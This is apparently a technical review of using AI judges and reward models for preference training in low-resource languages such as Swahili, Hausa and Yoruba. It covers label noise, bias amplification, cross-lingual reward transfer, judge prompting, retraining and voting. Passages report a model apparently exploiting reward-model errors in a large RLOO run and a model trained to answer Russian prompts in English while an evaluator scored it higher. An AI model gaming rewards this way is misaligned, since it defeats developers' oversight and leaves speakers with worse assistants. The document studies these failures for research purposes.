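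Wang and colleagues also prove that the method still works if the labels are cleaner than the developer assumed. However, the proof assumes that one answer is always truly better. Suppose readers split 90 to 10 between two answers, the labels are accurate, and the developer assumes that 30 percent are wrong. At that error rate, even a unanimous preference would appear as only 70 percent in the labels, so 90 percent would count as more than certain and training would keep increasing the difference in reward.

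### From rewards to answers

In reinforcement learning, the assistant is trained to write answers with high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as:

goal = average reward − *β* × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers, and *β* sets how heavily it counts. The best solution to this problem has an exact form:

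new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*)

Here exp(*x*) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*. A reward difference of *d* between two answers therefore multiplies the odds between them by exp(*d* / *β*).

With *β* = 0.5, perfect labels would multiply the odds of answer B by 81. The odds would be multiplied by 21 if 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and by 3.8 if 30 percent were. A model that started out giving A and B equally often would end up giving B 95 percent of the time with the 10 percent error rate and 79 percent of the time with the 30 percent rate. If English has the lower error rate and Swahili the higher one, Swahili speakers get a worse assistant even though the judge has no bias. A developer could use a smaller *β* for Swahili to strengthen the effect of its rewards, but this would also strengthen the effect of any bias in them.

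### Bias

Suppose another judge makes no random errors but adds 1 unit of reward to any Swahili answer that sounds like a translation from English. When two answers are equally good and only one sounds translated, the judge chooses that one 73 percent of the time, no matter how many labels are collected.

With *β* = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of translated-sounding text by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4. If 20 percent of the starting model's answers sounded translated and the answers were otherwise equally good, the share would rise to 65 percent. With *β* = 0.1, the odds would rise about 22,000 times and almost every answer would sound translated. These figures are limits, because developers usually stop training before the model reaches the exact solution.

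The bias reverses the judge's preference only when the natural-sounding answer is better by less than 1 unit, which means that readers prefer it less than 73 percent of the time. A natural-sounding answer that is better by 2.20 units still wins by 1.20. A bias of this size would cause errors mostly in close decisions, such as those about tone or politeness, and would seldom make the judge prefer an obviously dangerous answer.

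### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best solution and treats *β* times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability) as an answer's reward. Training then raises the probability of each labelled winner relative to the loser, so a wrong label directly makes the assistant more likely to give the worse answer relative to the better one.

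A label changes the model more when the model gives that label a lower probability. Suppose the model scores answer B 2.20 units above answer A. A label for B raises B's lead with a weight of 0.10, while a label for A reduces it with a weight of 0.90. If B is the better answer, one wrong label therefore cancels nine right ones. Reward models trained on Bradley–Terry comparisons behave the same way. With enough varied data, this balance produces exactly the differences in the table above. But Wang and colleagues warn that models can overfit to mislabelled pairs, because these pairs often receive the most weight.

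Soft labels limit the damage from a judge's errors when its probabilities reflect its uncertainty. If the reward model scores two answers equally, the training gradient is proportional to the label's distance from 0.5. A judge that wrongly gives the better Swahili answer a probability of 0.05 therefore produces a gradient nine times as large as one that gives it 0.45, because the distances are 0.45 and 0.05. Standard DPO lacks this protection because its labels record only which answer the judge preferred.

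In the supervised phase of Constitutional AI, training makes each revision more probable, whether or not it is good, without comparing it with other answers. In the invented example in the section on critiques, 21 percent of Swahili answers were still harmful after revision. A model that fitted those revisions closely would give harmful answers to about 21 percent of similar prompts. Random errors do not cancel out, because the model learns good and bad revisions in proportion to how often they appear. The reinforcement phase can remove some of these errors, but only if the judge detects what the critic missed, and the same model may do both jobs.

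### Experiments with corrupted labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of random errors in preference labels on two English tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users helpfully. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. They had a smaller model write pairs of answers, labelled the pairs using these scores, and then corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of the labels. After training the smaller model on the labels with DPO, they used the large model's uncorrupted scores to count how often its new answers beat its old ones.

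Each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, up to an error rate of about 30 percent. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent, when the model won more than half of its comparisons, but it made the model worse at 50 percent.

The researchers tried three kinds of error: reversing labels completely at random, reversing them more often when the answers were close in quality, and adding random amounts to the scores. At the same error rate, all three did about the same damage. None of them favoured a feature such as length or style, so the experiment does not show what damage a biased judge would do.

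*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) also reports that random errors lower win rates slightly. The table shows win rates after DPO on two sets of preference data, averaged over ten runs.

| Labels reversed | Anthropic HH | UFB |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

Reversing 40 percent of the labels lowered performance by only about 5 points. If a judge's extra errors in a low-resource language are random, these results are evidence against the worry. Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest judge in Liu and colleagues' exam test, was wrong on about 31 percent of Yoruba items, and training in both studies still worked well at that error rate. But judges make more mistakes on close pairs than on exam questions, and Gao and colleagues note that 20 to 40 percent of ordinary preference labels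 are already wrong. If a judge's error rate were 30 percent in English and 45 percent in Yoruba, the Yoruba rate would fall on the steep part of the curve.

Gao and colleagues reduced the harm from two of the three kinds of error by discarding pairs whose scores were close. Training improved even when this removed more than half the data. But they used the true scores to measure closeness, and a developer would not have those. If a developer used the judge's confidence instead, and the judge was less confident in Yoruba, the same cut-off would discard a larger share of the Yoruba data.

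Biased labels have a clearer effect. *From Constitutions to Control* describes an experiment in which a model recommended to a person either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers reversed a growing share of the labels that went against the gender stereotype. They fitted ordinary reward models to the labels, used these to select answers, and trained language models on the selected answers. The more labels they reversed, the more often the trained models recommended stereotypical jobs. The models also recommended more stereotypical films, although the researchers had trained them only on jobs.

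This is good evidence for the part of premise 3 about bias, although the experiment was not about language. It also suggests that a bias can spread beyond the subject where a judge showed it, so a bias towards translated-sounding Swahili in health advice might also affect answers about farming.

The researchers largely prevented the effect by scoring answers on separate written criteria. One criterion measured whether a model treated people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefited, so the reward could not directly favour stereotypes. They do not report testing whether this works for biases related to language.

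But written principles do not guarantee unbiased labels. In the same study, Gemma 3 12B ranked answers using Claude's constitution, which discourages flattering users by agreeing with them. The reward fitted to its rankings still slightly favoured answers that flattered users in this way. The reward for such answers was near zero when Qwen3 14B did the ranking and negative when GPT-OSS 20B did, so the bias depended on the judge.

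### Reward models used in another language

A developer can avoid bad Swahili labels by collecting none and training on English feedback instead. If this training also improves Swahili answers, a judge's weakness in Swahili matters much less.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on people's ratings in one language and used them to improve answers in another. They tested summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. They applied the reward models either through reinforcement learning or by having the language model write several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

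The borrowed reward models generally helped. For some language pairs, self-described native or advanced speakers compared the improved answers with the starting model's and preferred the improved ones in up to 70 percent of cases or slightly more. English was most often the best source, and a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language.

Wu and colleagues suggest a reason for this surprising result. A Spanish reward model may have learned to reward certain Spanish words that happened to appear in good answers, and a Spanish assistant could then raise its score by overusing them. An English reward model may also favor certain words, but they are English words that the Spanish assistant seldom writes. The support for this idea is weak, because the words in an answer alone explained only slightly more of the variation in scores when a reward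 model judged its own language (65 percent) than when it judged another (63 percent). Using a reward model from another language would not remove a style bias that applies in both languages, such as a preference for long answers.

The same study found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how much it helped. Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by accuracy and by the improvement they produced, and the two rankings were barely correlated (Kendall's tau of about 0.1). This weakens the link between premises 1 and 3, since a judge that scores lower on a test in some language won't necessarily produce a worse assistant. But the study had only six source languages, all with much more data than Swahili.

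Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared English reward models with ones trained in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, using 86,000 English preference pairs and machine translations of them. On a translated version of RewardBench, the English models were 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate on average than those trained in the test language. The main exception was ordinary chat in Chinese, where the English models were 11 to 14 points less accurate.

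Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best and worst of four answers to translated prompts, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs. In Chinese, the English reward model worked as well as the local one, and in the other three languages it worked better. In Spanish, it raised the model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by 9.3 points.

The local reward models learned from machine translations, so translation mistakes could explain part of their disadvantage. These results therefore do not show that English feedback beats good feedback from native speakers. They do suggest that using a reward model trained on English labels directly works better than translating those labels into the target language to train a new one. Wu and colleagues found the same in their own comparison, in which borrowed reward models won 58.8 percent of the time and those trained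 on translated data won 57.5 percent.

### Preference training in 23 languages

*Okapi* (2023), an early attempt at multilingual preference training, translated answers into English for ChatGPT to rank. The resulting models did worse than others with no preference training. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, suspected that the heavy use of translation was the cause and tried to train a model to avoid translated-sounding text.

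They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. For each prompt, one model answered in English and a program translated the answer, while a stronger multilingual model answered directly in the target language. A reward model from Cohere then compared the two answers and rejected the translated one 91 percent of the time. This is the opposite of the bias in the Swahili example above. But the translated answers also came from the weaker model, so the reward model may have rejected them for their content.

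Dang and colleagues used these labels to train Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, separately with DPO and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the assistant writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models with the original on 200 prompts per language. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

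| Training data | DPO, English | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, English | RLOO, all 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | +18.5 | +2.7 | +9.0 | +7.5 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | +22.0 | +4.7 | +25.0 | +18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | +8.0 | +9.9 | +16.0 | +16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | +26.5 | +11.2 | +18.0 | +16.4 |

Training only on English improved the other languages on average, which counts against the worry. Adding four more languages to the training data helped further, even in the 18 languages still missing from it. With RLOO, wins exceeded losses by 19.4 points in those 18 languages, compared with about 7 points in the 22 unseen languages after English-only training. A developer may therefore be able to improve a model's answers in a language without judging any answers in that language.

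But premise 4 compares speakers of other languages with English speakers, not with their own earlier position. After DPO on English alone, the model improved by 18.5 points in English and by an average of 2.0 in other languages, so the gap between English and the other languages probably grew. Gains from RLOO were more even across languages. The English figures have a margin of error of about 13 points because they come from only 200 prompts.

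The largest RLOO run, with 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, may be an example of premise 3. The model improved at first, then got much worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which had more chances to go wrong with so many languages and prompts. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because M-RewardBench found that reward models of this general kind lose more accuracy outside English than prompted judges do.

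There is also some evidence that English feedback about harm transfers. Hong and colleagues used English preference pairs that included safety data, and their English reward models were 0.2 to 4.5 points more accurate than the local ones on the safety part of the translated test. But none of the three studies tested whether the trained assistants gave fewer harmful answers, and none trained an assistant in Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba. An English judge also cannot teach an assistant that "banana" is an insult in Singapore if the subject never comes up in the English prompts or answers. Wu and colleagues expect less transfer on questions that depend on culture.

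### Models that teach themselves from English

Some newer methods use a model's English answers to improve its answers in other languages, without human labels. *LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) compared three of them.

- Language Imbalance Driven Reward (LIDR) has the model translate its English answer and labels the translation as better than the answer it wrote directly in the other language.
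- Implicit Cross-Lingual Reward (ICR) uses a model trained on English preferences to judge answers in other languages.
- LaCoMSA, the researchers' own method, rewards an answer for having nearly the same meaning as the model's English answers.

LaCoMSA uses a model's internal representations to measure how similar in meaning its answers are across languages. Earlier research had found that texts with the same meaning in different languages have similar representations in a model's middle layers. For each prompt, the model writes ten answers in English and ten in another language, such as Russian. LaCoMSA compares the middle-layer representation of each Russian answer with those of the English answers and uses the average similarity as the reward. It lowers the reward if the final layer looks more like English text than Russian text. The highest-scoring answers become the preferred answers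 in DPO.

Tran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. The average length-corrected win rate rose from 12.3 percent to 18.8 percent after one round of LaCoMSA and to 19.1 percent after two. It reached 18.2 percent with ICR and 13.9 percent with LIDR.

LIDR is similar to the biased judge in the Swahili example, because all its labels outside English favour the translation. It still improved the average win rate, perhaps because the translated English answers had better content. A second round of training made the model worse in most languages.

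LaCoMSA needs no judge, so it avoids a judge's errors in Russian, but it copies any flaws in the English answers. It may also penalize correct local differences, such as a Japanese answer that advises against tipping when the English one recommends it. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not capture meanings that depend on culture.

The languages they call "lower-resource" all have far more data than Hausa. When Soegeng and colleagues had a model learn from its own stronger language, its scores in Hausa and Assamese fell.

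### When the evaluator has the same blind spot

If a judge supplies the training labels and a similar judge evaluates the result, the effect of their shared bias can look like an improvement. In the Swahili example, training raised the share of translated-sounding answers from 20 to 65 percent. If nothing else about the answers changed, a judge with the same bias would prefer the trained model's answers to the original's about 60 percent of the time. Native readers who disliked translated-sounding answers as strongly as the judge liked them would prefer the trained model's answers 40 percent of the time.

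Tran and colleagues' results include a case of a judge missing a serious fault. They trained a version of their method, MSA, without the check for the right language. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10, and a separate program identified the language of each answer.

| | Before training | MSA, round 1 | MSA, round 2 | LaCoMSA, round 1 | LaCoMSA, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's score, Russian | 6.01 | 8.18 | 7.78 | 7.96 | 7.80 |
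| Answers in Russian | 57% | 30% | 14% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-4o's score, all five languages | 6.20 | 7.20 | 6.99 | 7.30 | 7.19 |
| Answers in the right language | 76% | 49% | 46% | 85% | 88% |

MSA trained the model to answer Russian questions in English, and GPT-4o gave its answers higher scores. The model from the first round of MSA has the highest Russian score in the table, although seven in ten of its answers were not in Russian. A developer who relied on that score would have chosen a model that many Russian speakers could not use.

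The problem showed up in a different test, in which GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers in the right language. In that test, MSA's win rate in Russian fell from 11.1 percent to 1.1 percent after two rounds. How an evaluation is set up can therefore matter as much as the choice of judge.

The next table shows who evaluated the trained models in the main experiments.

| Experiment | Source of the labels or rewards | Evaluator | Native readers |
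|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A reward model's scores, deliberately corrupted | The same scores, uncorrupted | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward models trained on human ratings | PaLM-2-L, GPT-4 and people | For some language pairs |
| Hong and colleagues | Reward models trained on synthetic preferences | A language model | No |
| Dang and colleagues | Cohere's reward model | GPT-4-Turbo | No |
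| Tran and colleagues | The trained model's own representations | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | No |

Gao and colleagues did not need native readers, because they had defined the ground truth themselves. The lack of native readers matters more in the other studies. Dang and colleagues deliberately chose an evaluator from a different company, but it agreed with their reward model on 87 percent of comparisons. They present this as a sign that the reward model was good, but it could also mean that the two models share some mistakes. Bevan's multilingual project also lacked native readers and relied on GPT-4o alone.

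The best reason to trust these results comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that borrowed reward models helped according to both human and language-model judges. For summaries, GPT-4 matched people's choices 69 percent of the time in English and 62 percent in Spanish, while people matched each other 63 percent of the time in English and 67 percent in Spanish. The reported gains from English feedback are therefore unlikely to be due only to errors by the AI judges, at least in languages like Spanish.

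None of these experiments varied the quality of the judge from one language to another and then had native readers assess the trained models, so premise 3 remains untested in the form that matters here. Researchers could test it by training four copies of a model on the same pairs of Swahili answers:

1. one with labels from native readers;
2. one with labels from an AI judge;
3. one with the readers' labels after reversing as many at random as the judge got wrong;
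4. one with no Swahili labels, only English ones.

A separate panel of native readers would then compare the four models' answers. If the second model did worse than the third, the pattern of the judge's errors would be causing harm beyond what their number alone causes. If the fourth did better than the second, the developer would be better off without the Swahili judge.

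## Translating, re-prompting, retraining and combining judges

A developer whose judge is unreliable in Swahili can change the language the judge works in, the wording of its instructions, the model itself or the number of models that vote. Each remedy has improved some judges, but most have also made others worse. Developers therefore need native readers to check whether a remedy works for their own judge and language.

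### The language the judge works in

There are three basic arrangements:

| Arrangement | Instructions and principle | Text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | English | Original | The judge misreads the text |
| Native-language judging | Language of the text | Original | The judge misreads the text or the instructions, or the instructions are badly translated |
| Pivot judging | English | English translation | The translation leaves out something the judge needed to see |

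An invented example shows what translation can lose. A young man in Nairobi asks an assistant to draft a message to his aunt about a flatmate who took his rent money. The assistant writes *Shikamoo shangazi, yule mshamba amekula ganji yangu*. A translation program turns this into "Hello aunt, that villager has spent my money".

- *Shikamoo* is a respectful greeting from a younger person to an elder. "Hello" loses the politeness.
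- *Mshamba* refers to someone from the countryside, but people use it as an insult, much like "yokel". "Villager" is neutral.
- *Ganji* is Nairobi slang for money, which sounds odd after such a formal greeting. "Money" hides the change of style.

A judge that reads only the English would find nothing that breaks a rule against demeaning people. The translator could add a note that *mshamba* is insulting, but would then be doing part of the judge's work.

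Pivot judging can still help when the judge reads English much better than the original language and the verdict depends on plain facts. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared an English-language judge's scores for translated answers with scores for the originals. The scores were very similar for languages with a high or medium amount of data, but differed somewhat for Zulu. The researchers suggest that translation from Zulu may have lost information. The judge may also have misread the Zulu originals, since the difference doesn't show which scores are right. The measure compares how often each score occurs, so it can miss changes in individual answers' scores that cancel out.

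### Nine prompts and four judges

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro compared all three arrangements. They tested nine prompting strategies on four open-weight judges in 27 languages, 20 of them African. The judges gave about 1.07 million scores, from 1 to 5, to translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to mathematics problems. Every text was a human-written reference answer, except in one set of translations.

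The baseline was a plain set of English instructions. Three other strategies dealt with language:

- English instructions with an added line that named the language and told the judge not to mark the text down for not being in English;
- instructions, criteria and scoring scale in the language of the text;
- English instructions to translate the text "mentally", write down its meaning in English and judge that.

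The remaining five gave the judge scored examples, asked for a score on each criterion first, asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the judge to act as an expert, or ran the reasoning three times and took the most common score.

The table shows how much the average score changed when the instructions were in the language of the text instead of English.

| Language | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
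|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Hausa | −1.56 | +1.19 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Igbo | +0.02 | +0.48 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Nearly all the texts in this experiment were meant to be good, so a low score was probably a mistake. If so, instructions in the target language improved Gemma's judgments and harmed Aya's, most of all in Yoruba. Higher scores do not usually mean better judgments, though, since a judge could raise its average by giving every text a 5.

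Gemma's gain is weak evidence about native-language judging in particular. Under the baseline prompt, which gave plain English instructions, Gemma scored correct answers an average of only 2.29 out of 5, far below the other judges. Its scores rose to the normal range under every other strategy, including those in English. The baseline prompt seems to have suited Gemma so badly that almost any change would have helped.

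Native-language instructions can lower scores even when the instructions are sound and the language has plenty of data. Aya lost 1.19 points in Persian, and both Qwen judges lost more in Spanish and French than in any African language. Mehrabi and colleagues list these three languages, along with Catalan, as ones where native speakers checked the instructions. Poor translation could still explain some of Aya's losses, because the instructions in other languages were not checked this way.

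The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of prompting strategy. Across all tasks, the judge accounted for 8.7 percent of the variation in scores and the strategy for 1.2 percent. The particular combination of the two accounted for another 5.6 percent, so a prompt that works well with one judge may not work with another. For summaries, the judge alone accounted for 43.8 percent of the variation.

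The judges also disagreed about which strategies were best. For translation, the rank correlation between judges was 0.46 in the four high-resource languages and 0.04 in the 18 languages with the least data. Mehrabi and colleagues interpret this as stability falling with resources, but the decline is uneven. The correlation was 0.02 for Catalan, Persian and Arabic and 0.39 for Hausa and Swahili, which have less data.

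Researchers need human verdicts to find out which strategy gives the most accurate scores. Mehrabi and colleagues had them for 12,565 machine translations in 11 African languages. The table shows the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores.

| Strategy | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions, expert role | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
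| English instructions, language named | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Instructions in the target language | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Judging its own English translation | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

All four judges did worse with text translated into English than with the original text and English instructions. Translation also gave the most even scores across languages of the three arrangements, so a developer choosing by consistency would have picked the arrangement that agreed least with people.

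The test put pivot judging at a disadvantage, though. It is hard to tell from an English version whether a Swahili translation sounds natural, while dangerous medical advice would usually still be recognizable in English. Each judge also made its own translation, and a dedicated translation program might have done better in languages the judge knew poorly.

Asking the judge to act as an expert had the highest average correlation. It adds only a few words to the prompt, so it is easy to try. But a correlation of about 0.4 leaves a lot of disagreement with people, and none of the prompts came close to removing it.

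A prompt can also address a bias the developer already knows about. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Raju and colleagues (2024) noticed that judges tended to prefer English answers even when the user had asked for another language. They adjusted their prompt to counter this.

### Judges trained for several languages

Retraining changes the judge itself. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained judges for English, Spanish and Basque. They started with 100,000 English examples, each with an instruction, an answer, a scoring guide, a reference answer, a score from 1 to 5 and an explanation. They translated these into Spanish and Basque with language models, then trained several Llama models on them, including Latxa, which had already been adapted to Basque.

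They tested the judges on two sets. RECON resembles the training data because a language model wrote its answers to deserve particular scores. FLASK has scores from three people and differs more from the training data. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and those in each set.

| Judge | RECON, English | RECON, Basque | FLASK, English | FLASK, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
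| Latxa 70B before training | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B after training | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Training improved the large Latxa model on the set that resembled its training data and made it worse on the other. Some of these values differ between the published tables, but the direction of each change is the same throughout. The trained model's English result on RECON, for instance, is 0.90 in one table and 0.83 in another.

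The decline on FLASK should concern developers of feedback models, who need a judge that can apply new principles to new kinds of answers. After training, the model gave more and more answers the top score and agreed less with people about harmlessness. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter Latxa model improved on both sets but still did worse on FLASK than the untrained large model.

GPT-5.2 had no special training as a Basque judge, yet it had by far the highest correlation with human scores on FLASK in Basque. M-Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge text in many languages, had the lowest in the table. The Basque figures may understate how well the judges evaluate Basque text, because FLASK's human scores are for the English originals and its Basque texts are machine translations.

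Zubiaga and colleagues also tested whether the scoring guide should be in the language of the answer. On RECON, judges did better when the guide was in English, even if they had trained on translated guides. With an English guide, judges trained on English guides reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for those trained on translated ones. On FLASK, the guide's language made little difference to the correlation. Together with the results from Mehrabi and colleagues, this makes English instructions a reasonable first choice. They also save a developer from translating a long constitution. But Gemma did better with native-language instructions, which is a reason to test those too.

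A model's ability in Basque mattered more than whether its training examples were translated into Basque. The small Latxa model trained on English examples had a correlation of 0.76 on RECON in Basque, while an ordinary Llama model of the same size trained on Basque examples had 0.72. A developer may therefore do better to start with a model that handles the language well than to translate training data for one that doesn't.

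The evidence on combining languages is mixed. In Zubiaga and colleagues' experiment, training on all three languages raised the average correlation on RECON from 0.72 to 0.77 in Basque but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.79 in English. Hercule is a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters for six languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Urdu. Doddapaneni and colleagues (2025) found that a separate version for each language worked better than one version for all six, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The correlation between Hercule's scores and human scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.78.

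Better general models have so far brought larger gains than special training. The table gives the accuracy Zhang and colleagues reported on preference pairs from the tests described earlier.

| Judge | Training as a multilingual judge | English (RewardBench) | Translated (M-RewardBench) | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 78.6% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | Yes | 76.7% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
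| Qwen 3 8B | No | 88.8% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| mR3 8B | Yes | 90.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% |

M-Prometheus, a specially trained judge, was 3.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on MM-Eval, but Qwen 3 was 16.6 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 without special training. The mR3 judge, built on Qwen 3, was 3.1 points more accurate than Qwen 3 itself. Special training still helped the stronger model, but a developer with an old judge should first try replacing it with a newer model.

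Anugraha and colleagues, who developed mR3, also asked 20 annotators in 12 languages to assess the reasoning of different judges. The annotators preferred mR3's reasoning, even in languages that have very little data and were absent from its training. This is encouraging for critiques because people have to be able to follow them, but a judge can still explain a wrong verdict well.

### A correction for translationese

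The judge in the previous table's last row can still favour text that reads like a machine translation. Zhang and colleagues designed a training method, DIBJudge, to remove this bias. The method tries to keep the two features they suspect of causing it, closeness to English and predictability across languages, out of the verdict:

1. Two small networks each produce a new representation of the text. One is for the verdict and the other is for the unwanted features.
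2. Training makes the second representation good at predicting the text's closeness to English and its predictability.
3. The judge learns to give correct verdicts from the first representation alone, while a penalty limits how much information that representation carries.
4. Another penalty reduces the correlation between the two representations, so that the unwanted features stay in the second one.

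The training program minimises a weighted sum:

loss = verdict error + *β* × information kept + *γ* × error in predicting the unwanted features + *λ* × correlation between the representations

The weights *β*, *γ* and *λ* set how much each part counts. When the finished judge gives verdicts, it uses only the first representation.

Zhang and colleagues compared DIBJudge with a judge that had ordinary training, measuring severity, the share of consistent verdicts that favour the machine text. DIBJudge's severity was on average 80 percent lower for reading questions, 56 percent lower for open-ended instructions and 75 percent lower for summaries, and low-resource languages improved most. The method also reduced two biases it did not target. The correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.55 to 0.31, and the share of consistent verdicts that favoured the judge's own writing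 fell from 31 to 22 percent.

DIBJudge was also more accurate than mR3 8B, which was trained on the same data. The version of DIBJudge built on Qwen 3 8B chose the better answer in 91.4 percent of the translated pairs in M-RewardBench, compared with 88.6 percent for mR3 8B, and in 87.5 percent of those in MM-Eval, compared with 85.3 percent.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from reduced bias, because severity also falls when a judge makes fewer random mistakes. The human text was always the right answer, so a judge could have scored perfectly by rejecting everything that sounded translated. Such a judge would pick the worse answer for Hausa speakers whenever the translated-sounding one gave better advice. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the severity reported for the complete method ranges from 0.03 to 0.15 across experiments.

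The method requires training and access to the model's internal representations, so a developer can use it on an open-weight judge but not on one available only through a company's interface.

### Majority votes

Several judges can vote on each answer. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 98 percent of the time.

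After finding that single judges were often inconsistent across languages, Fu and Liu combined Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse by majority vote. The table compares the kappa of the majority verdict with that of each model.

| Task and type of verdict | Lowest member | Highest member | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, yes/no | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics, yes/no | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
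| Translation, yes/no | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Dialogue, yes/no | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Summaries, yes/no | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Questions, grades | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics, grades | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Translation, grades | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Dialogue, grades | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Summaries, grades | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The majority vote was more consistent than the worst judge in nine of the ten cases. Fu and Liu count eight, because their comparison for mathematics grades uses 0.07 as the lowest kappa, although their main results give Aya 0.03. The majority vote was more consistent than the best judge in only two cases. Voting is therefore useful mainly to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, and a small check by native readers could identify that judge.

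Because Fu and Liu used only correct answers, these figures don't show whether voting helps judges to reject wrong ones.

Voting adds little when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, but half of each judge's mistakes come from one shared bias, such as a preference for translated-sounding Hausa. All three are then wrong on the same 10 percent of pairs. If their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 87 percent of the time. Adding more judges with the same bias can't raise this above 90 percent.

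In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges shared so many errors that it provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The panel did little or no better than its best member, and sometimes worse. Giving some judges more weight did not help, and a unanimous verdict was much less reliable than one from independent judges would have been. Judges may share even more errors in a low-resource language, since they were probably trained on the same few texts, but this is a guess.

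A cheaper option is to ask one judge several times. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an experiment by Devine (2024) in which GPT-4 ranked the same answers five times in different orders. Only 8.4 percent of the top-ranked answers kept the same rank in all five trials. Averaging repeated verdicts would reduce this kind of random variation but would not remove a bias that appears every time, and it would take several times as much computing.

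### Checking a judge with 200 pairs

Only labels from native readers can show whether the other remedies worked. Labeling a random sample of the training set, rather than all of it, can give a useful estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

Suppose a developer picks 200 pairs of Swahili answers at random from those it plans to use for training. A native reader chooses the better answer in each pair without seeing the judge's choice, and the two agree on 160 pairs, or 80 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error is:

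margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of pairs on which they agree and *n* is the number of pairs. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 percentage points. The agreement rate for the whole set is therefore probably between about 74 and 86 percent.

| Pairs | Margin at 80% agreement |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
| 800 | 3 points |

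Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. Saji and colleagues used 50 examples per language to check a judge that looked for translation mistakes in Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam. That is enough to identify a very poor judge, but not to distinguish 75 percent agreement with readers from 85 percent.

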